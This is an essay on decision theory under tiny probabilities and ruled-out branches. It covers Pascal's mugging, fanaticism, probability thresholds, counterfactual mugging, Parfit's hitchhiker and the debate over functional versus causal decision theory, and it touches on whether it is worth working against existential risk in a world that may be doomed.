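A critic may object that even a credence of one in a quadrillion could dominate the calculation in the same way if the possible reward were large enough. The standard example is *Pascal's mugging*, which grew out of informal discussions by Yudkowsky and others and was published by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2009. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) retells it. A stranger offers Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return for a small sum of money. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But if there is one chance in a quadrillion that he isn't, the offer is worth a thousand happy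 days on average, which is well worth the money. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller than that, the mugger can make up for it by promising more happy days.

On the usual theory of how evidence should change beliefs, a credence of zero can never rise. If Pascal put the chance at exactly zero, he would have to go on thinking the offer impossible even if the mugger took him to the Seventh Dimension and back several times. Counting bits doesn't protect him either, because going from one chance in a quadrillion to two is a gain of one full bit.

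Kosonen also describes Balfour's version, which is about extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says the brewery that makes his favourite ale also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. If Pascal agrees, he will have to spend every waking moment asking which of his possible actions is least likely to doom humanity.

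*Fanaticism* is the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, is better than a modest benefit for certain. It follows from expected value if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows how a series of attractive trades can lead to it. Each trade makes a happy life ten times as long and lowers the chance of getting it by a tenth of a percent. After about 50,000 trades, the chance is less than one in 10²¹. A person who accepts them all will almost certainly die soon, although she could have stopped when she had a 99% chance of living ten billion years.

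*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the conclusion for moral choices. Wilkinson compares saving one life for certain with a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion. The second seems better, and we can keep trading a slightly lower chance for many more lives until the chance of success is as small as we like. To stop the sequence, one must hold that at some point no number of extra lives makes up for a tiny drop in the chance. Wilkinson admits that some people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism. He puts more weight on other arguments, including that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on distant events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

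In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call views that accept such gambles reckless and views that refuse them timid, and find that both have troubling consequences. According to a *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a middle position, on which a person's preferences may be incomplete, so she need not be for or against such gambles in general.

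Wilkinson also distrusts the strong feeling that fanaticism must be wrong, because people similarly dismiss chances that clearly matter. In studies he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Others wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are weak evidence about one-in-a-quadrillion chances, but they bear directly on the feeling that a 1% chance of survival is no better than none.

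### Ignoring very small chances

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small chances as zero, whatever is at stake. He points out that a person who maximises expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested treating very small chances as zero in 1714.

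One of Monton's reasons is that nobody lives long enough for their luck to average out over one-in-a-quadrillion gambles. Maximising expected value works well for someone who takes the same gamble often enough for that to happen. Wilkinson replies that Monton may be right about choices that affect only one's own life, but that how well the whole world goes depends on countless choices by different people, whose luck can average out. His reply works less well for extinction, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, even if a million people work to prevent it.

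Nicholas Smith defends a weaker claim, that people *may* ignore very small chances. He argues that any reasonable rule must tolerate small errors, because nobody has the time to calculate probabilities with unlimited precision. If people may ignore an outcome with zero probability, they may therefore also ignore one whose probability is slightly above zero. Wilkinson objects that Smith's rule would need the same tolerance, so if people may ignore chances below some level, they may also ignore chances up to twice that level, then three times, until they may ignore everything. He adds that the version Smith seems to prefer is compatible with fanaticism, because its threshold can vary and fall below the probability of the least likely outcome in any ordinary gamble.

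Kosonen gives three suggested thresholds:

| Who proposed it | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, which sensible people ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 die within a day |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | A matter for each person's judgement, within reason |

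She argues that no threshold excludes exactly the choices that seem absurd. Someone who uses Monton's figure must still give up any certain, finite benefit for a chance just above that figure, if the prize is large enough. That seems hardly less fanatical than doing the same for a chance just below it.

Whether a chance falls below a threshold also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game in which someone picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number, and the player receives that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result is so unlikely that a player who ignored small chances would ignore them all. Someone could ignore a 1% chance of survival in the same way if it consisted of 20,000 different lucky events, each with one chance in two million, and they considered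 each event separately. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes a similar objection to ignoring improbable states.

One repair is to group together all outcomes that are equally good. Another, called *tail discounting*, is to rank the outcomes from best to worst and ignore only the extremes. But a person who does this can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose she uses Buffon's threshold and owns a ticket with one chance in 8,000 of a great prize. She values the ticket, but if a coin toss will decide whether she keeps it, her chance falls to one in 16,000, so she will sell her claim for a penny. If the coin then lands in her favour, she will pay a lot to get the ticket back. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise rule of this kind leads either to verdicts as extreme as fanaticism or to circular preferences.

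These problems don't show that Pascal should pay the mugger. A milder remedy is to allow for errors in the calculation. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to consider that he may have misjudged his expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would protect him from the next mugger.

### Where a 1% chance of survival falls

Buffon's threshold, the highest in the table, is 0.01%, and Pruss takes for granted that any threshold must be below 1%. Someone who thinks the chance of survival is 1% or 0.1% therefore can't dismiss it under any of these proposals. A chance of one in a million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but it is two billion times Monton's.

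People often miss how large this gap is. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects that "Pascal's mugging" has become a label for any argument that combines a low chance with high stakes. Critics of AI safety work sometimes use it this way, although Speyer says the leading advocates of that work have never claimed that the danger matters however unlikely it is. He adds that if the chance of *survival* were tiny enough, appealing to a wonderful future would also be a Pascal's mugging. But he also notes that wearing a seatbelt is sensible on a short car journey, even though the chance of a serious crash is about one in a hundred million.

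A small personal effect on a moderate chance is different. Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of survival, and one researcher's career would raise it by one in a hundred million. With 8 billion people alive, she would save 80 lives on average. She is very unlikely to make the difference, but survival and extinction are both realistic outcomes, so she isn't relying on a strange possibility like the Seventh Dimension. A million people like her would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point.

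Whether she may ignore her effect under a threshold rule depends on whether the rule applies to outcomes or to states. If it applies to outcomes, survival has a 30% chance, so it counts in full, as does any change in that chance. If it applies to states, the state in which her work decides the outcome has a chance of one in a hundred million. She should then ignore her effect under Buffon's threshold but not under Monton's.

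Kosonen shows how ignoring such states can end in disaster. In one example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. If there are 500,000 systems, each with one chance in 100,000 of stopping it, and all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if every operator ignores chances below Buffon's threshold, nobody fires. Kosonen considers letting the operators ask what they could achieve together. But then whether an operator should fire depends on how many other systems exist, even if those systems are far away and she can't influence them.

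The risks of driving without a seatbelt add up in a similar way. On Speyer's figure, 50,000 short journeys over a lifetime carry about one chance in 2,000 of a serious crash, which is well above Buffon's threshold, though the risk of each journey is far below it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but denies that it justifies any sacrifice, however large, for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge reward. Fastening a belt takes a second, while the researcher is giving up a career she might have preferred, so she first needs a reasonable estimate of her effect. She can make a rough one by dividing what her whole field could achieve by the number of people in it. Pascal has no similar way to find out whether the mugger's chance is one in a quadrillion or far less.

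## Can a branch that has been ruled out still count in favour of a choice?

People can argue about whether to treat a small chance as zero, but sometimes the evidence seems to settle the argument by ruling out even that chance. Still, a situation can look hopeless when it isn't, and a person who gives up too readily may never learn that they had a chance.

After a mine collapses, rescuers bang on a pipe and listen for an answer. Suppose one collapse in ten leaves survivors whom they could reach by digging. In 40% of those cases no answer comes, because the miners are unconscious or the pipe is broken. In the other nine collapses out of ten, everyone below is already dead. The rescuers hear nothing in 95% of these, and in the remaining 5% they mistake shifting rock for knocking. In 1,000 collapses, they would find:

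| | Survivors below | Nobody alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Something like an answer | 60 | 45 | 105 |

When the rescuers hear nothing, the chance that someone is alive is 40/895, or about 4.5%. That is less than half of what it was before they listened, but well above zero. If they always gave up when they heard nothing, they would abandon 40 of the 100 mines that had survivors.

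Whether rescuers should dig depends on how much effort it takes. If they dug in every silent mine, they would reach survivors about once in 22 attempts, and a team at a single silent pipe has the same chance. So an official who writes the rule in advance and a team that decides on the spot will agree, as long as they value lives and effort in the same way. Neither needs an unusual decision theory. The team gives weight to the mines with survivors because it may be at one of them.

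Suppose the rescuers now have a gas sensor that gives a certain reading only when the air below has killed everyone. If they stop digging at that reading, they abandon no survivors. The official and the team agree again, and this time the mines with survivors have no bearing on the choice. The two could disagree only if what happened in those mines somehow depended on what a team would do at a mine without survivors.

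### A coin that landed the other way

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case with this kind of dependence. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells a woman that it has tossed a fair coin and that the coin landed tails, so it asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet Omega again.

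| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she had known about the game before the toss, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused, which would have made paying the cheaper option. But Omega tells her nothing until the coin has landed. Nesov also rules out the idea that another version of her is collecting the prize in some other Everett branch, by assuming that the coin lands tails in nearly all of them and that the heads branch is contrary to fact.

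A causal decision theorist refuses to pay, because the money would buy nothing. An updateless agent compares two policies, paying when Omega asks and refusing. She values each using the credences that made sense before the toss, one half each for heads and tails, and keeps those credences even after she learns how the coin fell. Paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing, so she hands over the $100.

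To act as she would have wanted to commit herself to act, an agent has to choose a policy instead of an act and also stop conditioning on what she has observed. If she compares the same two policies after raising her credence in tails to 100%, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth zero, so choosing a policy is not enough by itself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes this point using causal graphs.

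*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a general reason to choose policies this way. An agent who chooses a policy can always pick the one that matches what she would do if she decided afresh after each observation. An agent who decides afresh can't always do the reverse. The best policy is therefore never worse than deciding afresh, when we judge both from the earlier standpoint. (Critics ask why that standpoint should still matter to someone who has seen the coin.)

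Such a policy may also require an agent to refuse blackmail. A blackmailer who threatens only the people he expects to pay will leave a known refuser alone. If an updateless agent receives a threat anyway, she may still refuse, even when refusing does her great harm, because the same policy prevents the threat in other branches.

Paying can be the better choice even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega is right with probability a, paying is worth 0.5 × (10,000a − 100) on average. Refusing is worth 0.5 × 10,000 × (1 − a), because Omega sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Paying is better whenever a is above 50.5%, which is only slightly better than guessing, because the prize is so much larger than the payment.

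*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a version with two card players. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. When her card is low, she would like to show it, because Bob will say zero and she will lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one, and her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% every time and she loses only 25 cents. To get the lower average loss, she has to give up 25 cents when she holds a low card so that she loses less in the branch where she drew a high one.

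Alice can plan for this because she knows both cards she might draw. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless reasoning makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. People facing a new kind of catastrophe may have no earlier credences to return to, because nobody had thought of the danger before the bad news came.

### At the cash machine

In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is dying of thirst in a desert. A driver offers to take him to town if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she is very good at reading faces and gives lifts only to people she thinks will keep their word. He is now at the cash machine in town, so the branch where he dies has been ruled out. Should he pay?

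Suppose death counts as a loss of $1 million, and the driver judges people correctly 99% of the time. A man who would pay loses $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000). A man who would refuse loses $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000). Once a causal decision theorist is safe in town, he has no reason to pay. Unless he has bound himself to pay, the driver will probably see this in his face and leave him in the desert. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying had a far lower expected loss before the driver decided.

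In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the hitchhiker case to support their own theory, which relies on what they call *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators that multiply 7 by 8 must show the same answer because they are doing the same sum, although neither affects the other. In the same way, the driver in the desert and the man in town both work out what he will do at the cash machine. He asks which answer would have the best results. If the answer is "refuse", the driver reaches it too, and he dies in the desert. If the answer is "pay", she takes him to town and he loses $1,000. He prefers the second result, so he pays.

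This requires him to imagine dying in a desert that he has already left. If the driver never makes mistakes, a man who reaches town and refuses to pay is a contradiction. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* points out that anything follows from a contradiction, so it makes no sense to ask how well such a man does. The question does make sense if the driver has a small error rate. If he picks a random number from 1 to 10,000 and gives everyone who asks a ride when the number is 1, a man who refuses to pay will occasionally reach town, and we can compare his result with that of a man who pays.

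Soares splits the problem of an imperfect driver into two cases. If the driver misread the man, everyone agrees that he should keep the money. If she read him correctly, he could not have reached town if he were going to refuse to pay, so he should think of refusing as dying in the desert. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wonders whether the man could reply that he is plainly in town, so refusing would just show that the driver had misread him. Soares answers that the man would be wrongly treating the driver's accuracy as something he controls.

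Soares says that in the man's place he would pay without having made any commitment, because when he stands at the machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He thinks it is a misunderstanding to explain the payment, as people often do, by saying that the man should act as he would have committed himself to act. He needs only the right way of working out what would happen if he acted differently, which he can use at any time. He rejects the charge that he throws away a guaranteed $1,000, because he thinks that option was never available. But he accepts that a critic can fairly say he is imagining the wrong thing.

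How to imagine the right counterfactual is still partly an open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on functional decision theory, says that a full statement of the theory will need to explain logical counterfactuals and when two procedures count as similar. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* interprets the original theory as updatelessness plus a different view of what depends on what. The woman facing Omega needs both parts, as the climbers did. Even if her decision fixes the prediction, she has a reason to pay only if she still gives heads a weight of one half.

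### When the closed branch makes a difference

Most closed branches give us no reason to do anything, even on these theories. Suppose q was a person's credence in a branch before she learned that it was closed. Her policy prescribes an act c in that branch and an act o in the branch she is in. If each act affects only its own branch, the policy is worth

q × V(c) + (1 − q) × W(o),

where V and W are the values of the two branches. Changing o doesn't change the first term, so the best choice of o is the one that makes W(o) largest, whatever q is. An updateless agent who learns that this branch is closed will then do exactly what an ordinary agent would do. The closed branch matters only if its value also depends on o, so that we have to write V(c, o).

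The climbers deciding whether to leave the hut's emergency food show the difference. Leaving it was the better policy only because their pilot refused to fly for people who would eat it. If he had been willing to fly for anyone, their chance of rescue would have been 2% either way. Leaving the food would then only have added a 98% chance of a hungry night, so they should have eaten it.

Anyone who wants to apply these theories to survival therefore has to say how the saved branch depends on what she does in this one. One possibility is that someone in the saved branch predicts her choice, as the pilot, the driver and Omega do. The prediction has to be about what she would do in this branch, and it has to affect what happens in the saved one.

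People can easily overlook a missing link of this kind. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined a company selling $100 lottery tickets door to door, with a prize of $10,000. Only two tickets are left, and one of them must win. You aren't home, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you pay him back? Several readers thought so, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But another noticed that nothing in the story implies Bob would have kept a winning ticket from someone who wouldn't pay for a losing one. If he would have given you the prize anyway, the winning branch gives you no reason to pay. You may still want to pay because Bob is your friend and did you a favour.

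There may also be predictors who reward the opposite behaviour. Another commenter invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a woman planning in advance thinks she will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so she should plan to pay only if p is below about 33%. The same problem arises for someone who carries on in a doomed world because a rescuer elsewhere might reward persistence. A rescuer might equally prefer people who know when to save their strength, so she needs some reason to think the first kind is more common.

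Even without a predictor, people in two branches may be running the same decision procedure, and they needn't be copies of each other to do so. Soares imagines a game in which he and Carlsmith both do well if they cooperate. He expects that they would recognise the game, do the same short calculation and make the same choice. If they each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, they would draw different things, because much more of their personalities would be involved. Likewise, the choices of two strangers who ask whether a project is worth the effort may be linked if simple arithmetic settles the question, but hardly linked if the answer depends on their moods or on a conversation one of them had last week.

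Finally, she may be unable to tell the branches apart, like the rescuers at a silent pipe. They can't choose to dig only at the silent mines with survivors, so whatever they do on hearing nothing, they will also do at the silent mines without survivors. This is the only link that works without a special decision theory, because she hasn't ruled out a branch that she can't distinguish from her own.

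### Working in a world that may be lost

These links came up in an argument about why anyone who expects extinction from AI should work to prevent it. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed that people in branches where humanity survives could bargain with the AI in branches where it doesn't. He quoted Soares's doubt about such bargains. Even if we give humanity a 20% chance of survival, Soares said, it doesn't follow that humanity survives in 20% of Everett branches, because the outcome is probably "grossly overdetermined" one way or the other. If survival now required 75 quantum coincidences, each with an even chance, the surviving branches would have a total weight of one in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 38 billion trillion.

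In the discussion that followed, Matolcsi asked why Soares worked on AI safety if he believed this. Matolcsi argued that one career could hardly change an outcome so firmly fixed, and that buying malaria nets would do more good. Matolcsi suggested Soares might answer that even if his own world is lost, people in other worlds have the same evidence and reason in the same way, and some of those worlds could still go either way. If his decision is correlated with theirs, he has a reason to work on AI safety even in a world where it achieves nothing. Matolcsi added that Soares could not consistently accept this argument while dismissing the correlations that a bargain between branches would need.

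Soares gave a simpler answer by asking whether someone in a completely deterministic universe should give up just because its fate is fixed, even though she doesn't know what it is. He was himself unsure, for instance, how far argument could move the public, or how sensibly governments would respond if it did. He agreed that his choices have a point only in worlds where they affect survival, and said he is motivated by the worlds where Earth merely looks beyond saving. Likewise, the rescuers keep digging at a silent mine because the miners may still be alive.

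Matolcsi replied that quantum events affect important parts of a person's life, including whether they are born or fall ill. If Soares's work matters, humanity should do slightly worse in the branches where he was never born or lost months to an illness. Another participant supposed that without Soares the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by one in 10 billion. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have prevented his birth and so changed the risk by that amount. This change is trillions of times larger than one in 2⁷⁵, so if his career makes even this much difference, the outcome can't have been so firmly fixed when he was born. The participant argued that a week of illness could have a similar but smaller effect over the last ten years.

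Soares accepted that the outcome is still this open in some of the worlds he finds plausible. For the worlds where Earth is utterly doomed, his best guess was that even 75 well-chosen quantum events would not save it now, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. These two views are compatible. Suppose a researcher is 95% confident that nothing she does can matter, and thinks there is a 5% chance that her work would reduce the risk by one in a million. Her expected effect is a reduction of one in 20 million. This figure is the same whether the surviving branches of the hopeless worlds have a weight of one in a billion or one in 2⁷⁵, provided she can't change that weight.

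Correlation often adds nothing to a case like hers. If the people whose work could decide whether their world survives have the same evidence as she does, she may be one of them, and that uncertainty already gives her a reason to work. Counting everyone who reasons as she does multiplies the effort along with the benefits. If all 895 teams at silent mines decide to dig, they reach survivors in 40 mines, so the chance of success per dig is still about one in 22.

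It can matter when success requires several people to act together. Suppose two teams must dig from opposite ends of a silent mine to reach anyone, and they can't communicate. If both dig, the chance of a rescue is 4.5%. A team that thinks the other is only 10% likely to dig, regardless of its own choice, would put the chance of a rescue at 0.45% if it digs. But if both teams are sure to reason the same way from the same facts, a functional decision theorist would treat their choices as one and count the full 4.5%. A participant in the discussion made a related comparison with voting, where one person's effort may make no difference even though many people's efforts together do.

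When a person has conclusive evidence that her world is lost, it is harder to show that her decision correlates with those of the people on the edge. They don't have that evidence, since their worlds can still be saved. A procedure that responds to evidence can lead them to work and her to stop, just as a team can dig when a pipe is silent and stop when a gas reading is fatal. Her decision to stop would then be little evidence of what they do. To establish the correlation, she has to show that the same procedure produces both decisions regardless of the difference in evidence, or that someone in their branch acts on a prediction of what she would do in hers.

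Human character might provide a link of the first kind, because people can't always make such fine distinctions. Suppose that teams who allow themselves to stop at a fatal gas reading lose some determination, and so also give up at a quarter of the silent mines where they should dig. In the 1,000 collapses, they would abandon 10 mines with survivors. A causal decision theorist could accept this as a reason to train rescuers never to stop, if the lives saved were worth the wasted digging. The theorist could also accept it as a reason for a team to keep digging today, if stopping would weaken its resolve at the next mine. But if this is the team's last mine and nobody will ever learn what it did, only something like the updateless argument would support digging after the reading. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, wrote under Matolcsi's post that he no longer fully endorses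 it, although he still prefers it to any other specific theory he knows.

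## Why give no weight to branches one cannot affect?

A rescue team that keeps digging after a fatal gas reading saves nobody at this mine, and if this is the team's last mine, the digging saves nobody anywhere. Causal decision theorists conclude that the team has no reason to keep digging. They see an act as a means to an end, so its worth depends on what it would bring about, and digging here does not help miners who are alive somewhere else.

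Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, gives a formula that covers the versions of this view held by David Lewis, James Joyce and several other philosophers. For each way w that the world might be, let D_A(w) be how good the result would be if the person did A there, and let C(w) be her credence in w. The value of A is then

V(A) = Σ C(w) × D_A(w).

A branch adds to this sum only if she thinks she may be in it or thinks her act would bring it about.

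People often feel they control more than they do. In one of Gallow's examples, you choose between a left box and a right box. Yesterday someone predicted your choice, and you are certain the prediction is accurate. If the prediction was "left", each box holds $100, and if it was "right", each holds $10. Many people want to take the left box. *Evidential decision theory*, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you had done them, makes the left box worth $90 more. But a friend who could see inside would see the same amount in both boxes, whatever the prediction was, so any money you pay for the left one is wasted. Gallow thinks the preference comes from confusing control over what you believe with control over what is in the boxes. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news".

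The charge fits someone who keeps working in a lost world because doing so would be a good sign about people like her elsewhere. It fits an updateless agent less well, because she knows that the news is bad and that nothing she does will improve it, yet still acts on her old policy. To object to her, causal decision theorists need a principle about which considerations may still count after an agent learns the news.

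### Risks already borne

The economist Peter Hammond stated such a principle and called it *consequentialism*, a word that moral philosophers use for something else. A decision problem can be drawn as a tree that splits wherever someone chooses or chance intervenes. Hammond held that the decision at each choice point should depend only on the part of the tree still ahead. Two people with the same remaining options and risks should therefore choose alike, however they got there.

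This is awkward for people with the preferences Allais described. Suppose a woman squares probabilities and so prefers lottery A, a certain million, to lottery B, which adds a small risk of getting nothing in exchange for a chance of five million. She now learns the result in stages. First she hears whether the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, in which case she gets a million and has nothing to decide. If it is one of the first eleven, she chooses between a sure million and ten chances in eleven of five million. Beforehand, the plan of taking the sure million is worth 1 to her and the plan of gambling 0.990. But if she reaches the choice and considers only what can still happen, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she takes it. She therefore carries out the plan she ranked lower, which she would have paid in advance to prevent.

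Critics use cases like this to argue that such preferences are irrational. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that she doesn't have to look only ahead, because risks she has already borne can affect how she values what remains. If she still counts the 89 tickets that might have won, the sure million remains the better choice. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his complaint that the critics assume Hammond's principle. That principle is close to the sure-thing principle applied to choices made over time, and people with these preferences reject the sure-thing principle.

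Machina's best-known example is about a mother with one treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she prefers tossing a coin to handing it to one of them. The daughter wins the toss. Her brother points out that their mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. If the mother looks only ahead, he is right, and he would be right again after every toss he lost. Machina expects her to tell him that he has had his chance. His chance of winning lay in a branch that is now closed, where the coin fell the other way, but it is still her reason for refusing him.

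A defender of Hammond can answer that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat given after a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat given without one. She can then look only ahead and still refuse. This saves the principle but weakens it, since almost any choice can be defended if the outcome is described to include enough of the past. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss how the older debate about risk carries over to fairness. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if people value features of a risk for their own sake, their choices over time can't show that they are irrational.

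So a closed branch can matter to someone who cares how she arrived where she is. But that doesn't show that the woman whom Omega asked for $100 after the coin landed tails should pay. She cares only about money, and each branch contributes separately to her average number of dollars. Omega's prediction, not her preferences, connects her two branches, so a defender of paying needs a different argument from Machina's.

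### A bomb in plain sight

Omega asked for only $100, but in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill puts the agent's life at stake. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and she will burn to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note saying that the simulation took the right box, so the bomb is in the left. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The woman has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

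Under functional decision theory she should take the left box. We can see why by comparing the two policies she might have for what to do on seeing a bomb, with her death counted as a loss of $10 million:

| On seeing a bomb | Average cost before the prediction | Cost now that she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | a millionth of a billionth of a cent | her life |
| Take the right box | $100 | $100 |

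If she is someone who would take the left box, the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves it empty, so she leaves unharmed without paying. At this value for her life, taking the left box is the better policy as long as the predictor's error rate is below about one in 100,000.

MacAskill thinks the verdict is absurd, and he proposes a principle it violates. Under *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a person who knows for certain what state the world is in and what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility to do this. If someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain, he says a similar principle for near-certainty would be enough.

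Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory, replied under the post that a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that whole procedure. Given the error rate in Bomb, things could have gone differently, and almost always do. By this measure the woman who takes the left box has the best policy. Her death is like losing a bet that had a one in a trillion trillion chance of failing, and the loss doesn't mean she was wrong to take the bet.

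But a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas the woman can still take the right box and live. Nobody is holding her to the bet, and nobody gains if she honours it. The defence also commits Demski to treating identical rooms differently. Suppose a second woman faces the same boxes and the same bomb, but someone put the bomb there at random. Everyone agrees that she should pay the $100. Both women can bring about exactly the same results, so the only reason for the first to burn is how someone who is now dead decided where to put the bomb.

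*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an August 2025 defence of FDT, relies on the link between the woman and the predictor. Both compute the same function, so her choice and the prediction should agree. But if she takes the left box in this room, her choice does not match the prediction.

Another defence is that she may be the simulation. If the simulation also sees a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the woman or the predictor's copy of her, and a copy that takes the left box saves the real woman $100. A causal theorist could accept this reasoning, but then whichever box she expects to take turns out to be the better choice. If she expects to take the left box, she should be almost sure she is the copy, because the real woman would hardly ever see a bomb, and the copy does better by taking the left box. If she expects to take the right box, both of them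 see bombs, so she should think it about as likely as not that she is real, and paying $100 is far better than a 50% chance of burning. However, this defence changes the case, because she would no longer know which branch she was in, like the rescuers at a silent pipe. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post from June 2026, removes the doubt by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows she isn't the simulation.

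Defenders can make a better reply, that Guaranteed Payoffs also implies the man at the cash machine should keep his money. He knows that he is in town and that paying the driver will cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing. Yet many people who would never take the left box think he should pay.

In a case from the June 2026 post, everyone on Earth falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those who would, thirty years later, cut off a leg for no benefit. Suppose waking is worth 100 and the leg 5. People who would cut it off get 0.999 × 95, or about 95, on average, and people who wouldn't get 0.1. If you wake, should you cut off your leg thirty years later? This is the hitchhiker's problem with a leg in place of the fare. The woman with the bomb was extremely unlucky, but here the predictor was right about the people who cut off their legs, as it almost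 always is, so a defender can't set the case aside as a rare misfortune. Somebody who would pay the driver but keep the leg needs to explain the difference. The size of the loss doesn't explain it, because waking is worth twenty times as much as the leg.

### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a journal. He later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

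In one of Schwarz's cases, a blackmailer has learned a secret that would ruin you and will keep quiet for a single dollar. You will never meet another blackmailer, so you have no reputation to protect. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. A functional decision theorist refuses, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

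He also objects to how the theory arrives at its answer. Refusing scores well only because of the branches where no threat comes, and in those branches nobody refuses anything. That makes sense as a way of scoring policies, but we still need a reason to think that the act the best policy prescribes is also the best act.

In another case, a man wonders whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Suppose he values a childless life at 10, a life with children at 2 and never having existed at 0, and is 90% confident that his father reasoned as he does. If the theory favors staying childless, he has only a 10% chance of existing, so that option has an expected value of 1. Having children has a value of 2, so he has them. A causal decision theorist in the same position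 stays childless and has a life worth 10. A commenter objected that if each generation was bound to decide as the last one did, the story would contradict itself. Schwarz replied that he meant the link between generations to be unreliable, and that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which functional decision theorists do better here.

Functional decision theory's advice also depends on how a prediction was made. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only whether people are Scottish or English and has noticed that Scots tend to choose one way. She isn't running anyone's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading a functional decision theorist treats her success as a mere correlation and ignores it. In the June 2026 post, a genetic test and a simulation always give the same prediction, yet the theory gives different advice depending on which one is used. A person in a doomed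 world who hopes that someone in a saved world has predicted her choice would therefore need to know both how the prediction was made and how accurate it was.

### The best disposition and the best act

Causal theorists can agree that it is better to be the kind of person who pays the driver. MacAskill separates the standard by which we judge an act from the procedure a person should follow. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but players do better by following rules such as keeping the queen back early on. He suggests applying causal decision theory to everything we can evaluate, including characters and habits as well as acts. On this view, the hitchhiker should be someone who pays, since drivers rescue such people, but once he is in town the right act is to keep the money. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because the first verdict is about a character and the second is about an act.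 He expects that what we should program into an AI will be messier than any of the named theories and will depend on what the world is like and how much computing power the system has.

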